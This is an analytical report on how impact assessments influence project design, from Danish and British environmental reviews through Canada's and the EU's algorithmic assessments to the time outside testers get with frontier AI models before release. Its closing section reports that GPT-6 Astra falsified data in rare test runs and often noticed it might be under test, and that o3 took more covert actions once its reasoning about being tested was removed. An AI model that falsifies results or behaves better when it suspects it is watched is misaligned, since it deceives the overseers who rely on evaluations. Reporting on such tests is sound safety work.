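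Other researchers have found broadly similar amounts of change. Cashmore and colleagues report that in British studies from the 1990s, between about half and two-thirds of developers modified their designs. In one of these studies, 47 percent of projects had minor changes and 11 percent had major ones. A survey of 100 Dutch projects found that assessment affected the design of 52 percent. The exception is a 1996 European comparison, in which 95 percent of projects changed and most of the British modifications were of "major significance". It covered only six projects in each of three countries, and different researchers judged the changes in each country, so the higher figure may reflect the researchers' standards as much as the projects.

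The British figures show when designs changed but not who was responsible. Some changes may have been unrelated to the assessment, and those made before publication include ideas from the developer's own consultants, who are not outsiders.

### Public comments, inquiries and consent

Evidence from the end of the process is less encouraging. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri and colleagues, 2019) used software to compare how much attention draft US environmental impact statements for water and energy projects, the public's comments on them, and the final statements gave to different kinds of impact. The aim was to see whether the final statements had moved towards the public's concerns. The study found no substantive change in emphasis between the drafts and the final versions.

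This is good evidence that comments seldom make an agency rethink what its statement is about, but weaker evidence about whether they change the projects themselves. An agency might move a pipeline away from a village in response to a comment and describe the new route in much the same words. Software that measures emphasis would probably miss this change, but the Danish researchers could have found it because they read the files and interviewed the people involved.

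In Britain, some disputed projects go to a public inquiry, where a planning inspector hears evidence from both sides. A 1995 study by Jones and Wood, summarised by Cashmore and colleagues, examined ten of these inquiries. All the inspectors gave the environmental findings at least some weight in their recommendations, but they reported that none of the projects changed before or during the inquiry because of those findings. The developers reported one that did. Ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but by the time a dispute reaches an inquiry, the developer has a reason to defend its submitted design rather than improve it.

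The assessments did not often change the consent decision either. In the larger British sample, about a third of planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. When researchers asked what would have happened without it, only one officer thought the decision would have been reversed, while 47 percent thought the assessment had made no difference. The remaining half mentioned other benefits, such as information they could use to set conditions on the project.

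The gap between those answers is a reason to be cautious about self-reported influence. People who have worked through a long assessment tend to feel that it mattered, and many researchers in this field rely on asking them. When planning officers said an assessment had more than a marginal influence, their written reports on the project did not reflect it. Conditions are probably the most reliable effect of the late stages. In an international survey from 1996, 72 percent of respondents said assessments were very or moderately influential in setting conditions, compared with 48 percent for choosing where a project was built.

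Cashmore and colleagues blame part of the problem on the report. Many countries' procedures treat it as an audit of a finished design, wrongly assuming that the designers will stop work while someone writes it. In practice they keep working, so the report can be out of date when it appears. One British researcher found that the design changed after publication in half the cases studied. Such changes can make the report's proposals for reducing harm obsolete, and the developer may build a design that nobody has assessed.

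### Why developers change plans early

Better information does not explain the early changes very well. Claire Gronow interviewed 52 people with long experience of assessments, including developers, regulators, specialists and campaigners, for *Forcing action* (2018), her doctoral thesis at Griffith University in Australia. She concluded that assessments matter because they force developers to act, and that no other mechanism does this in the same way. But she found that the procedural steps, and the large amounts of information they generate, had little influence on developers or on those who granted consent.

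If the reports do not persuade developers, the need for approval is the most likely reason they change their plans. A developer who expects an authority to demand a change, or to delay the project until it gets one, can save money by making the change first. This anticipation gives outsiders influence before they comment on the project, but only if the developer believes they can obstruct it later. Another section covers what gives people that power in AI.

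Danish livestock farmers had a clear incentive to avoid a full environmental impact assessment. Screening a farm took ten weeks on average, while farms that needed a full assessment waited an average of 25 months for a decision. Christensen and colleagues studied 98 screening cases and found changes in 44, made about as often before the application as after it. Asked what they had gained by changing a plan early, applicants and consultants most often said that the project had avoided a full assessment. Others said they got a quicker decision.

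Developers also have to know what the authority will want. About a third of the county officials had noticed that livestock projects increasingly arrived with problems already solved, because the same consultants handled one farm after another and had learned the county's requirements. Gronow found that whether a developer's team took the environment into account depended most on its ability and experience. Industrial firms changed their projects least before applying, but this may be because they already dealt with the county regularly as their pollution regulator. Officials said these firms knew the rules and came with nearly finished plans.

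Developers sometimes overestimated the risk of refusal. One official told the Danish researchers that applicants seemed to believe a project with serious environmental consequences could not go ahead. The official said the county could in fact approve a very dirty project if it wanted to. For those applicants, expecting a refusal had some of the same effect as a strict rule.

Anticipating an assessment does not always benefit the environment, however. Danish law required a full assessment for farms above 250 animal units, a standard measure of livestock numbers, and many pig farmers applied to expand to exactly 249. The threshold made a farm smaller only if its owner would otherwise have kept more animals. Two farmers in the sample of full assessments applied for more animals than they had planned to keep, to avoid repeating the procedure a few years later.

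Danish practitioners call the informal bargaining before or during screening "grey" assessment. A survey of 121 of them, described in *The ‘grey’ assessment practice of IA screening* (2015), found that it was common and affected the formal decisions. Some practitioners used it to save the cost of a full assessment, though some also had environmental reasons. Neighbours might benefit from changes made this way, but they would seldom have a chance to comment on them. Almost all the suggestions for changes to farms before an application came from the farmers and their consultants, and a few came from county officials.

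Researchers can easily overlook changes made before the application. Christensen and colleagues found such changes in only five of the 36 full assessments when they read the files, but in 17 out of 33 when they interviewed developers and consultants. A study that relied on official documents would have missed at least two-thirds of these changes. Most county officials did not think such changes were common either, because they usually first saw a project when the application arrived.

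Projects that are never proposed are even harder to find, because they leave no records. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that an effective assessment system deters developers from proposing plans that are clearly bad for the environment. This may be the most valuable thing it does. The low rate of refusals and radical changes could therefore mean either that assessments achieve little or that developers have learned not to propose projects that would fail.

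Even allowing for these hidden effects, few people in the field describe assessments as transformative. Gronow (2022), in *Influence of EIA on project planning and design*, calls their influence modest and highly variable, and says they rarely lead to profound change. In a 2016 survey cited by the Office for Environmental Protection, 13 percent of respondents thought assessments had led to extensive changes in projects, while 42 percent thought they had mainly led to limited changes.

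### The American attempt to force early assessment

Anticipating a review can change a project only if the review comes before the agency commits to the project. The National Environmental Policy Act is meant to ensure this by requiring federal agencies to include an environmental statement in every recommendation or report on a proposal for major action that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies did not always comply. In 1977 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies were deciding to start designing or building public works before completing their statements. GAO's *The Environmental Impact Statement* (1977) concluded that statements seldom caused long delays but would be more useful if agencies prepared them earlier.

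Preparing an environmental impact statement took an average of 31 months in 29 cases that GAO reviewed. An agency that waited until it had chosen a site would have to stop for years or carry on without the results. GAO wanted agencies to do the work during planning, when they could weigh environmental effects together with cost and engineering. For projects that needed a site, GAO suggested that both the draft and final statements compare the alternatives before the agency chose a site. Late statements could also cause the delays that agencies feared, because an agency might have to halt a project to write the statement and then replan the project if the statement identified a better option.

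If assessment starts earlier, there may not yet be a project to assess. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making*, a law article from the act's early years, observes that nobody needs an impact statement every time two officials discuss an idea. But for many projects, agencies make the decisions with the greatest environmental effect as general policy, long before they propose anything specific enough to require a statement. A highway department assessing a particular road, for example, may have decided years earlier that the region's traffic would go by road rather than rail.

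Courts gave opponents of projects a power that the act did not spell out. In January 1971 a federal court temporarily stopped work on the Cross-Florida Barge Canal, which Congress had authorised in 1942. Builders had reportedly finished a third of its structures and a sixth of the whole project, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1971). President Nixon ordered an end to construction the same month. The opponents succeeded even at this very late stage, but they had a judge and then a president on their side, which few people who comment on a draft statement can expect.

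Judges have also ruled against agencies that made a commitment before assessing its effects. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the government had signed an agreement to support a whaling proposal by the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, before it assessed the environmental effects. A federal appeals court held that the assessment had come too late to be objective and ordered a new one, which again found no significant impact. Even when a court makes an agency repeat the steps in the right order, it can't easily remove officials' preference for the answer they first wanted.

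The Supreme Court has since reduced this leverage. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had ruled that the federal regulator should have examined more fully the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers and in how much detail. It added that courts need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think that a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

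That last condition is hard for objectors to meet. In the British sample, only one planning officer thought the decision would have been different without any assessment, let alone with a slightly better one. If American officials are similar, few flaws will be serious enough to undo an approval, and developers will have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, first issued in 1978, which had prohibited agencies from taking steps that would limit their choice of alternatives before they finished an assessment. The act still requires a statement, and earlier rulings against premature commitments remain, but each agency now relies on its own procedures. In 2023 Congress set a general deadline of two years for completing a full statement. This should shorten the wait that GAO complained about, but it doesn't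 necessarily mean that statements will come earlier in a project's planning.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Unlike most AI developers, developers whose projects undergo environmental assessment need permission to proceed. A company that wants to build a motorway must show the authorities its plans, whereas Anthropic could decline to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Danish and British figures are therefore a poor guide to what voluntary consultation can achieve. About half the Danish projects changed before the application, but the developers knew they would have to apply. An AI company that doesn't need permission has less reason to look for problems in advance, unless it expects lawsuits, bad publicity or the loss of customers.

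AI developers that do face a review may well behave as the Danish farmers did. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would give companies a reason to stay just below the limit. Repeated reviews could also help. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, and if outside testers applied the same published criteria each time, the companies could fix predictable failures before testing began. The testers would then report fewer problems, and observers might wrongly conclude that the testing had stopped working.

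Environmental assessors can also know more at an early stage. Engineers can estimate the noise from an unbuilt runway because they have measured many others. The K2-Horizon team could forecast test scores from small experiments, but predictions of how people will misuse a new model, or whom it will harm, are much less certain. An assessment of an AI system before training would probably have to focus on its purpose and data, and leave many questions about its behaviour until there was a model to test.

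Environmental planning and AI development differ most after approval. Once an airport has built a runway, objectors can hope for restrictions on night flights but not for a different runway. AI companies can still change safeguards and release terms after approval, so late input may achieve more in AI than in environmental planning. But a model may behave differently after an update, so a single approval before release would not be enough. Environmental practitioners have a similar problem. In a report by the Office for Environmental Protection, the improvement they most often wanted was better monitoring of a project's actual effects.

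## Technology assessment and algorithmic impact assessment

Environmental assessors usually examine one project of a familiar kind, but someone assessing a new technology may have no earlier example to learn from and no planning application to respond to. Governments first gave this work to experts. Until 1995, for instance, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which forecast the effects of new technologies to help lawmakers decide what to fund or regulate. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006) identify two weaknesses in this approach: the forecasts were uncertain, and finished technologies were hard to regulate. Together, these problems are known as the Collingridge dilemma, and researchers have proposed several ways around it.

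### Public debate before research directions are set

In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) argued that public engagement should move "upstream", to the point where scientists and funders are still choosing what to work on. Their main cautionary example was GM Nation?, the British government's 2003 public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. An independent evaluation found that the debate had too little money, mostly failed to reach people who were new to the issue and left too little room for deliberation. Wilsdon and Willis thought its timing was perhaps a bigger flaw, because it came after biotechnology companies had committed themselves to GM crops, too late to influence the direction of research.

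The government also never explained what it would do with the findings. An earlier debate on the same terms might have achieved just as little, so GM Nation? is weak evidence that timing alone was the problem.

The pamphlet's better argument is about which questions people get to discuss. Officials and scientists tend to ask whether a technology is safe. Members of the public also ask who needs it, who will control it, who will benefit and who will take responsibility for surprises. Many of these questions don't depend on a forecast. For example, people can ask who will own a crop's seeds before anyone has predicted its effect on insects. This partly answers the objection that early input is based on too little information.

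Wilsdon and Willis contrast GM crops with human embryology, where public debate began in the 1980s with a government committee under Mary Warnock and kept pace with the science. Many people thought this had gone much better. But Britain also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, so the debate was connected to a body with real power.

Early public debate can have little effect if it isn't connected to policymaking. In 1994, nine years before GM Nation?, a panel of ordinary citizens spent three days questioning experts on plant biotechnology in front of more than 300 people in London. The organisers had no clear way to get the panel's conclusions into policy. Genus and Stirling describe a similar criticism of later engagement exercises, which often remained marginal while funders and companies made the main commitments elsewhere, sometimes at an even earlier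 stage.

### Constructive technology assessment

Dutch researchers and officials tried to bring outsiders into the design of technology. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997), describe a shift from assessing a technology's impacts to broadening the process of designing, developing and introducing it. They were responding to an old division of labour in which some agencies promote technology and others regulate it afterwards.

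*Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) says that developers, regulators and the people who will use or live with a technology should interact from early in its design and continue as it changes. Somebody usually has to organise this, such as a government agency or a company employee whose job is to work with outside groups.

Schot illustrates the difference with car manufacturers, who invite drivers to try a new model and fill in a questionnaire. If the questions cover only comfort, speed and acceleration, drivers will appear to want more of all three. Nobody has asked them how they would like to get around. Residents of the Dutch city of Groningen had much more freedom in 1995, when they held four workshops on traffic congestion and proposed several feasible traffic systems. But the engineers who designed the city's traffic systems weren't there, so neither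 side could learn from the other. Schot thought this defeated the purpose.

Schot proposes three criteria for judging such a process. Anticipation means looking for social effects regularly, because unexpected ones keep appearing. Reflexivity means that participants treat technical choices and their social consequences as parts of the same design. Social learning means that developers, users and regulators revise what they want as they learn from one another.

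Schot also recommends keeping designs flexible so that developers can postpone or reverse choices. One example is a waste disposal site designed to allow later changes that would reduce its risks. This gave designers and local groups time to negotiate what counted as safe. It also addressed the second half of the dilemma, since operators could act on later knowledge without starting again.

The three criteria are hard to use as evidence of influence, though, because they describe the quality of the process. A project could meet all three and still produce the design its engineers wanted from the start. Schot accepts this uncertainty, treating broader participation as worthwhile in itself and assuming that better technology will eventually follow.

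The Dutch experience that Schot reviews is mixed. A technology assessment institution introduced the idea but later gave up its prominent role in promoting it. A programme on sustainable technology planned to make the method integral to its work but used it only in very limited areas. The redesign of Rotterdam harbour's infrastructure followed many of the same principles without using the name.

### Adjusting decisions in the laboratory

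Fisher and colleagues looked for a chance to intervene between the early choice of research and the later regulation of products. In their terms, upstream decisions are about what research to authorise, midstream decisions are about how to carry it out, and downstream decisions are about whether to adopt the result. Midstream, researchers have some results and can picture specific applications, but can still change their methods and aims fairly easily.

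Fisher and colleagues call their approach midstream modulation, meaning small adjustments to work in progress. Researchers already make such adjustments, called de facto modulation, when an experiment fails or a colleague criticises their plan. Modulation becomes reflexive when researchers notice the wider influences on their choices and the possible effects of those choices, and goal-directed when they deliberately adjust the work towards a social aim.

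The paper acknowledges that chances to change a technology's direction may be few, and that greater awareness may not lead researchers to do anything differently at first. Engineers also learn to leave out broader considerations to keep their problems manageable, so a conversation with the public may give them new concerns but no idea how to act on them in the laboratory.

Fisher turned the idea into a practical method, first in a laboratory that Mahajan ran and then in the Socio-Technical Integration Research programme, known as STIR. The programme placed social scientists and humanities scholars in about 20 laboratories in several countries, usually for around 12 weeks. They met the same researchers regularly and talked through whatever decision was current, using four prompts:

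- opportunity: what has come up that calls for a decision?
- considerations: what matters in making it?
- alternatives: what else could the researcher do?
- outcomes: what might follow, and for whom?

For example, a chemist choosing a catalyst might consider cost and yield first and think of toxicity only at the last prompt. If a safer catalyst would work as well, the chemist could switch to it that afternoon.

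Some participants changed how they handled and disposed of nanomaterials, and others came up with new ideas for experiments. Many public debates have not affected research work in this way. But the changes mostly concerned methods and safety, because the funders had already decided that the research should go ahead.

The laboratories had also agreed to take part, so researchers with no time or patience for such conversations are probably missing from the results. The visitors recorded changes they had themselves encouraged, and a laboratory may revise its safety procedures in any 12-week period even without a visitor. A fair test would include similar laboratories without a visitor, preferably including some that had not volunteered.

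In AI, the closest equivalent would be an outsider who sat with the K2-Horizon team during its small experiments on training data, when a question about the data could still have changed the main training run.

### Flexibility and power

Much of Collingridge's advice that Genus and Stirling consider neglected is about limiting the cost of mistakes. One of its main concepts is control cost, the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. For cases where nobody can estimate this cost in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if they fail.

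Collingridge also listed warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing built from standard parts and the US space shuttle. Training a leading AI model also takes a great deal of capital and specialised computing equipment.

Another of Collingridge's ideas, the hedging circle, explains how a poor commitment can look like a good one. Energy planners forecast high demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, so the forecast seems to have been right. The planners now fear a shortage more than overbuilding, so they keep expanding the same system.

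Early decisions can draw on experience with similar technologies even when nobody can forecast how the new one will behave. The child-care benefits scandal, for example, was a reason to choose a plan for Smart Check that the city could easily abandon, though the scandal was not evidence that Smart Check itself was biased.

Genus and Stirling's sharpest criticism is about power. Constructive technology assessment and related approaches have dealt mainly with scientists, funders, policymakers and companies, and less with campaign groups and ordinary citizens. Collingridge also did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give those people influence over much more powerful organisations. In a 1992 book, however, Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", which design workshops and conversations in laboratories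 do not give participants.

Small, reversible steps may also be too slow for a problem such as climate change. Genus and Stirling acknowledge this, but suggest only that many small changes can sometimes add up to a large one.

### The SPICE field test

The review of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British research project, did have some power. The researchers were studying whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. Most of the work involved computer models and laboratory experiments, but the team also wanted to test a way of delivering the particles. It planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon tethered one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water would not have affected the climate.

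The public research councils funding the project made the test conditional on a review by a panel that included natural and social scientists. The team had to meet five requirements:

- the test was safe;
- it complied with the relevant regulations;
- the team had explained the project's nature and purpose clearly to interested parties;
- it had described possible future uses and their effects, with a way to review these as knowledge improved;
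- it had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel met in June 2011. It was satisfied with the first two points but wanted more work on the others.

In September the research councils postponed the test, which the team had planned for October. By then the press had reported the plan, and environmental campaigners wanted it cancelled. In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the project's leader, announced that the test would not take place. He cited the lack of agreed rules for this kind of research and a patent application on related technology. Two people connected with the project had filed the application before the project received funding, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

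The postponement was largely due to the review, which had identified specific work that the team had not done. The campaign peaked at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from the review's. The project team itself made the decision to cancel, for reasons that went beyond the panel's requirements. But the delay probably mattered, because a test in October 2011 could have been over before the patent became a public problem.

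An ordinary safety review would have let this test proceed, since spraying a little water over an airfield harms nobody. Opponents objected to what the test might lead to. The panel could consider this only because the research councils' requirements covered future uses, and it could delay the test because the councils controlled the money. Two of the researchers who later wrote an influential account of the case had helped run the review and had some stake in its reputation, but the sequence of events is not in dispute.

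### Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Canada applies a similar idea to government software. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before putting such a system into production, publish the results, and update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. The directive does not apply to private companies' own decisions.

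The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's purpose, its data and the effects of its decisions. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels. At level I, a decision has little effect and is easy to reverse. At level IV, the effects are very serious and may be permanent. The level determines the department's obligations. For example, higher-level systems need review by independent experts, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

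Government guidance tells departments to fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, then again before launch to check that the answers are still accurate. The first round could influence the choice of data or even the system's purpose. But departments are only required to complete the assessment before production, so one that ignored the guidance could do its only assessment after making all the main design choices.

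The scoring may also encourage shallow changes. Measures such as consultation and data quality checks can be useful, but they also let a department lower its score, and so its obligations, without changing the system's target or purpose. A system like Smart Check could have gained credit for bias testing without anyone having to ask whether the city should be looking for fraud this way.

The completed assessments are public, but they are poor evidence of what departments changed. Each form describes a system at one moment and does not record what the department would otherwise have built. A low score could mean that the system was harmless from the start, that the department made the design safer because of the questionnaire, or that someone understated the risks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need successive versions of the form and interviews with the people involved,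 like those in the Danish environmental study.

### How companies may absorb the duty

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, gives impact assessments for private companies two goals. One is to make developers consider social harms early, while they can still prevent them. The other is to create a record of decisions and the reasons for them, which regulators can use to hold companies to account and write better rules.

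Both goals depend on the companies' cooperation. Only the people building a system know which data they rejected or why they chose one target over another, so a regulator has to leave them some discretion. Selbst expects companies to interpret the duty in line with their existing priorities, especially profit and avoiding liability. A legal department might, for instance, discourage engineers from writing down doubts that could later come up in court. The company could then complete every required document but learn very little.

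Selbst therefore thinks the first goal will be difficult to meet in the short term, but is more hopeful about the second. Regulators can learn even from incomplete records how an industry works and which questions they should have asked. Over time, keeping such records may also become a normal part of engineers' jobs.

This view is less optimistic that assessment will change designs than the environmental evidence might suggest, but a duty to write a report is weaker than a need for permission. Selbst recommends fitting the requirements to the way developers already work, by asking for information at "pause points", when a company can readily provide it. For a language model, the end of each training stage might be a suitable point. The regulator would then receive records while later stages could still be changed, although the data from the completed stage would already have shaped the model.

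### The European Union's fundamental rights assessment

The EU's AI Act instead requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, not from the providers that develop and supply it. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry one out when they use most kinds of system that the act classes as high-risk because of their purpose. So must companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance.

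The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them. It must also set out arrangements for human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority, but can decide to start using the system without waiting for approval.

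A good reason to put the duty on deployers is that they know who will use the system and what will happen to the people it flags, while the provider may not. A system that ranks applications may be fairly harmless when a city uses it to allocate library grants but dangerous when the city uses it to investigate welfare recipients.

By the time a deployer carries out its assessment, the provider has usually chosen the target, gathered the data and trained the model, so the findings come too late to inform those choices for that version. Providers do have their own duties to manage risks and check their data. A hospital or bank that finds a problem can refuse to buy the system, restrict its use or add human checks. To change the model, it has to persuade the provider, which is easier for a large customer than for a small town. But a public body that builds its own system, as Amsterdam did, can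 start the assessment while the design is still open.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that need a fundamental rights assessment.

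The amendments kept the assessment but made it easier to complete. A deployer that has already assessed a system's effects on personal data can refer to that earlier assessment or copy relevant parts of it. The EU's AI Office must also develop a questionnaire to simplify the task. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the cross-references could narrow the assessment to data protection. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, opposed weakening the act, but Smart Check partly supports its concern because the project passed its data protection reviews despite the welfare recipients' wider objections.

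High-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the new date will be subject to the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a commentary from a European non-profit law centre, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before that first date. That would resemble Danish pig farmers staying just below the size limit.

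The exemption could also discourage late corrections. Suppose that in 2028 an outside audit finds that a bank's older credit-scoring system is unfair to some applicants. Adjusting the approval threshold would probably leave the system exempt, but rebuilding the model with different data might count as a significant change and make the system subject to all the new duties. The bank and its supplier would then have a legal reason, as well as a financial one, to adjust the threshold instead of rebuilding the model.

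## How long outside testers get before a model is released

Outside testers of leading AI models get access earlier than the hospitals and banks in the previous section, but often only a few days earlier. They usually receive a model after most of its training and shortly before release. Their findings depend partly on how long they have to test, and the developer's options for responding depend on how long before release the testers report.

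### Access from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Developers do not consistently publish the dates of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, collects dates from system cards and testers' reports. miclchen compiled it with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the originals, so individual entries could be wrong. Other sources support some of them. METR confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, gives the same starting date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The entries for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the exact dates for GPT-5, come only from miclchen's list.

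The last two rows of the table come from the companies' own documents: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Dashes mark details missing from these accounts.

| Model and release | Tester | First access | Version tested | Time for testing | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from August 2022 | – | – | – |
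| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | – | 6 days | 3 days after testing ended |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week before release | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | Almost none |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | Early checkpoint first | 3 weeks | 6 days after preliminary results on 1 August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 September | Early snapshot | Under a week | Under a week |
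| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 November | – | 8 days | About 4 days after testing ended |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January | Two checkpoints | – | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | Two checkpoints | 8 days | – |
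| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | – | – | 10 business days | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | – | Near-final version | 3 days | – |

SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research tests for deception and sabotage. Apollo had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time. The UK institute was excluded from testing Mythos 5.1, though it had tested Mythos 5, as Ticong reported.

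The main official guidance on testing time is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act. It describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. Of the models in the table, GPT-5 came closest. METR first had access exactly four weeks before release, but its active testing took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the launch. METR had half the recommended minimum with Mythos 5.1, and Apollo had three days with Astra, less than a sixth of the minimum.

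Some companies report longer periods. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access that Google DeepMind gave any outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro was three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no leading company that appeared to have given testers more than 20 business days. The paper relied on public information, whereas xAI gave its figure in a survey and did not name its testers. Both statements could therefore have been made in good faith, but xAI's is hard to check.

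### Reports that testing time is shrinking

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was safety-tested for six months before release, while testers of its o3 model had only days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report. People involved said that tests had become less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Google and Meta. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated testing had made the process more efficient.

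Testing time has probably fallen since GPT-4, but comparing "six months" with "days" exaggerates the drop. The six months seems to be the whole period in which people tested GPT-4, whereas "days" is the time individual testers of o3 had. At least one group had longer with o3. According to miclchen's list, METR's work on o3 and a smaller model lasted 15 days by OpenAI's account and three weeks by METR's own.

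Most of the fall in testing time had happened by late 2024, and since then the time has varied a lot between models and testers. In spring 2024, outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its launch. METR had six days with o1-preview that autumn and three weeks with GPT-5 the following summer.

In July 2026 some testers said they were again getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests, so they could not run large tests even in the time they had. Good tests had also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test using unpublished software flaws. Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

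The dates in the companies' own system cards support the testers' complaint, although testers have an interest in asking for more time and access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the fact that the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose whether to share an unreleased model, so a tester has "to stay on their good side". A tester who insists on another two weeks may not be invited to test the next model.

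### Time, access and information

Charnock and colleagues treat time as one of three limits on outside testing, along with access to the model's internals and information about how the company built and tested it.

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, or lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets testers examine and alter all of the model's internal states. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a company's closed model.

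Giving testers more access to a model can partly make up for giving them less time. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester with black-box access might have to ask thousands of times to see it, but one who can read the model's word probabilities can estimate the rate directly.

Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the number of attempts matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo could find this rare fault in three days because OpenAI allowed it a high volume of requests. This supports OpenAI's point about automation, and it means that the number of days alone is a poor measure of how thorough a test was.

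But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the testing period was short and the model showed awareness that it might be being tested. It mentioned this possibility in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

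Deeper access would help with this problem. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Testers who can only send requests and read answers cannot make such edits. Apollo therefore wants outside testers to get the same kinds of access as a company's own staff, unless the company can show that the testers don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the experiment is direct evidence that ordinary tests can make a model look safer than it is.

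The third limit is how much information testers get about the subjects covered in training, the instructions the model will run under, the company's own test results and its safeguards. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests on a small number of tasks. This was an efficient use of ten business days, but it made the conclusion depend heavily on what Anthropic chose to share.

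Companies can also attach conditions to the information they give testers. METR said that because it had seen sensitive material while testing GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its published report. METR said at the time that no other report on its website had required such review and approval.

The three limits affect each other. A tester with three days has no time to read hundreds of pages of internal results, and more documentation won't reveal a hidden behaviour that only shows up in the model's internal states.

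### How the length of a test affects what it finds

Some simple arithmetic shows why a few extra weeks could matter. Suppose a model has one serious fault, which testers would take 60 days to find on average. Suppose also that their chance of finding it is the same every day until they succeed. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then

*P*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/60),

where exp is the exponential function. The second column of the table gives the results. The third assumes that testers first need five days to set up their tests, during which they find nothing.

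| Length of access | Testers start at once | Testers need five days to set up |
|---|---|---|
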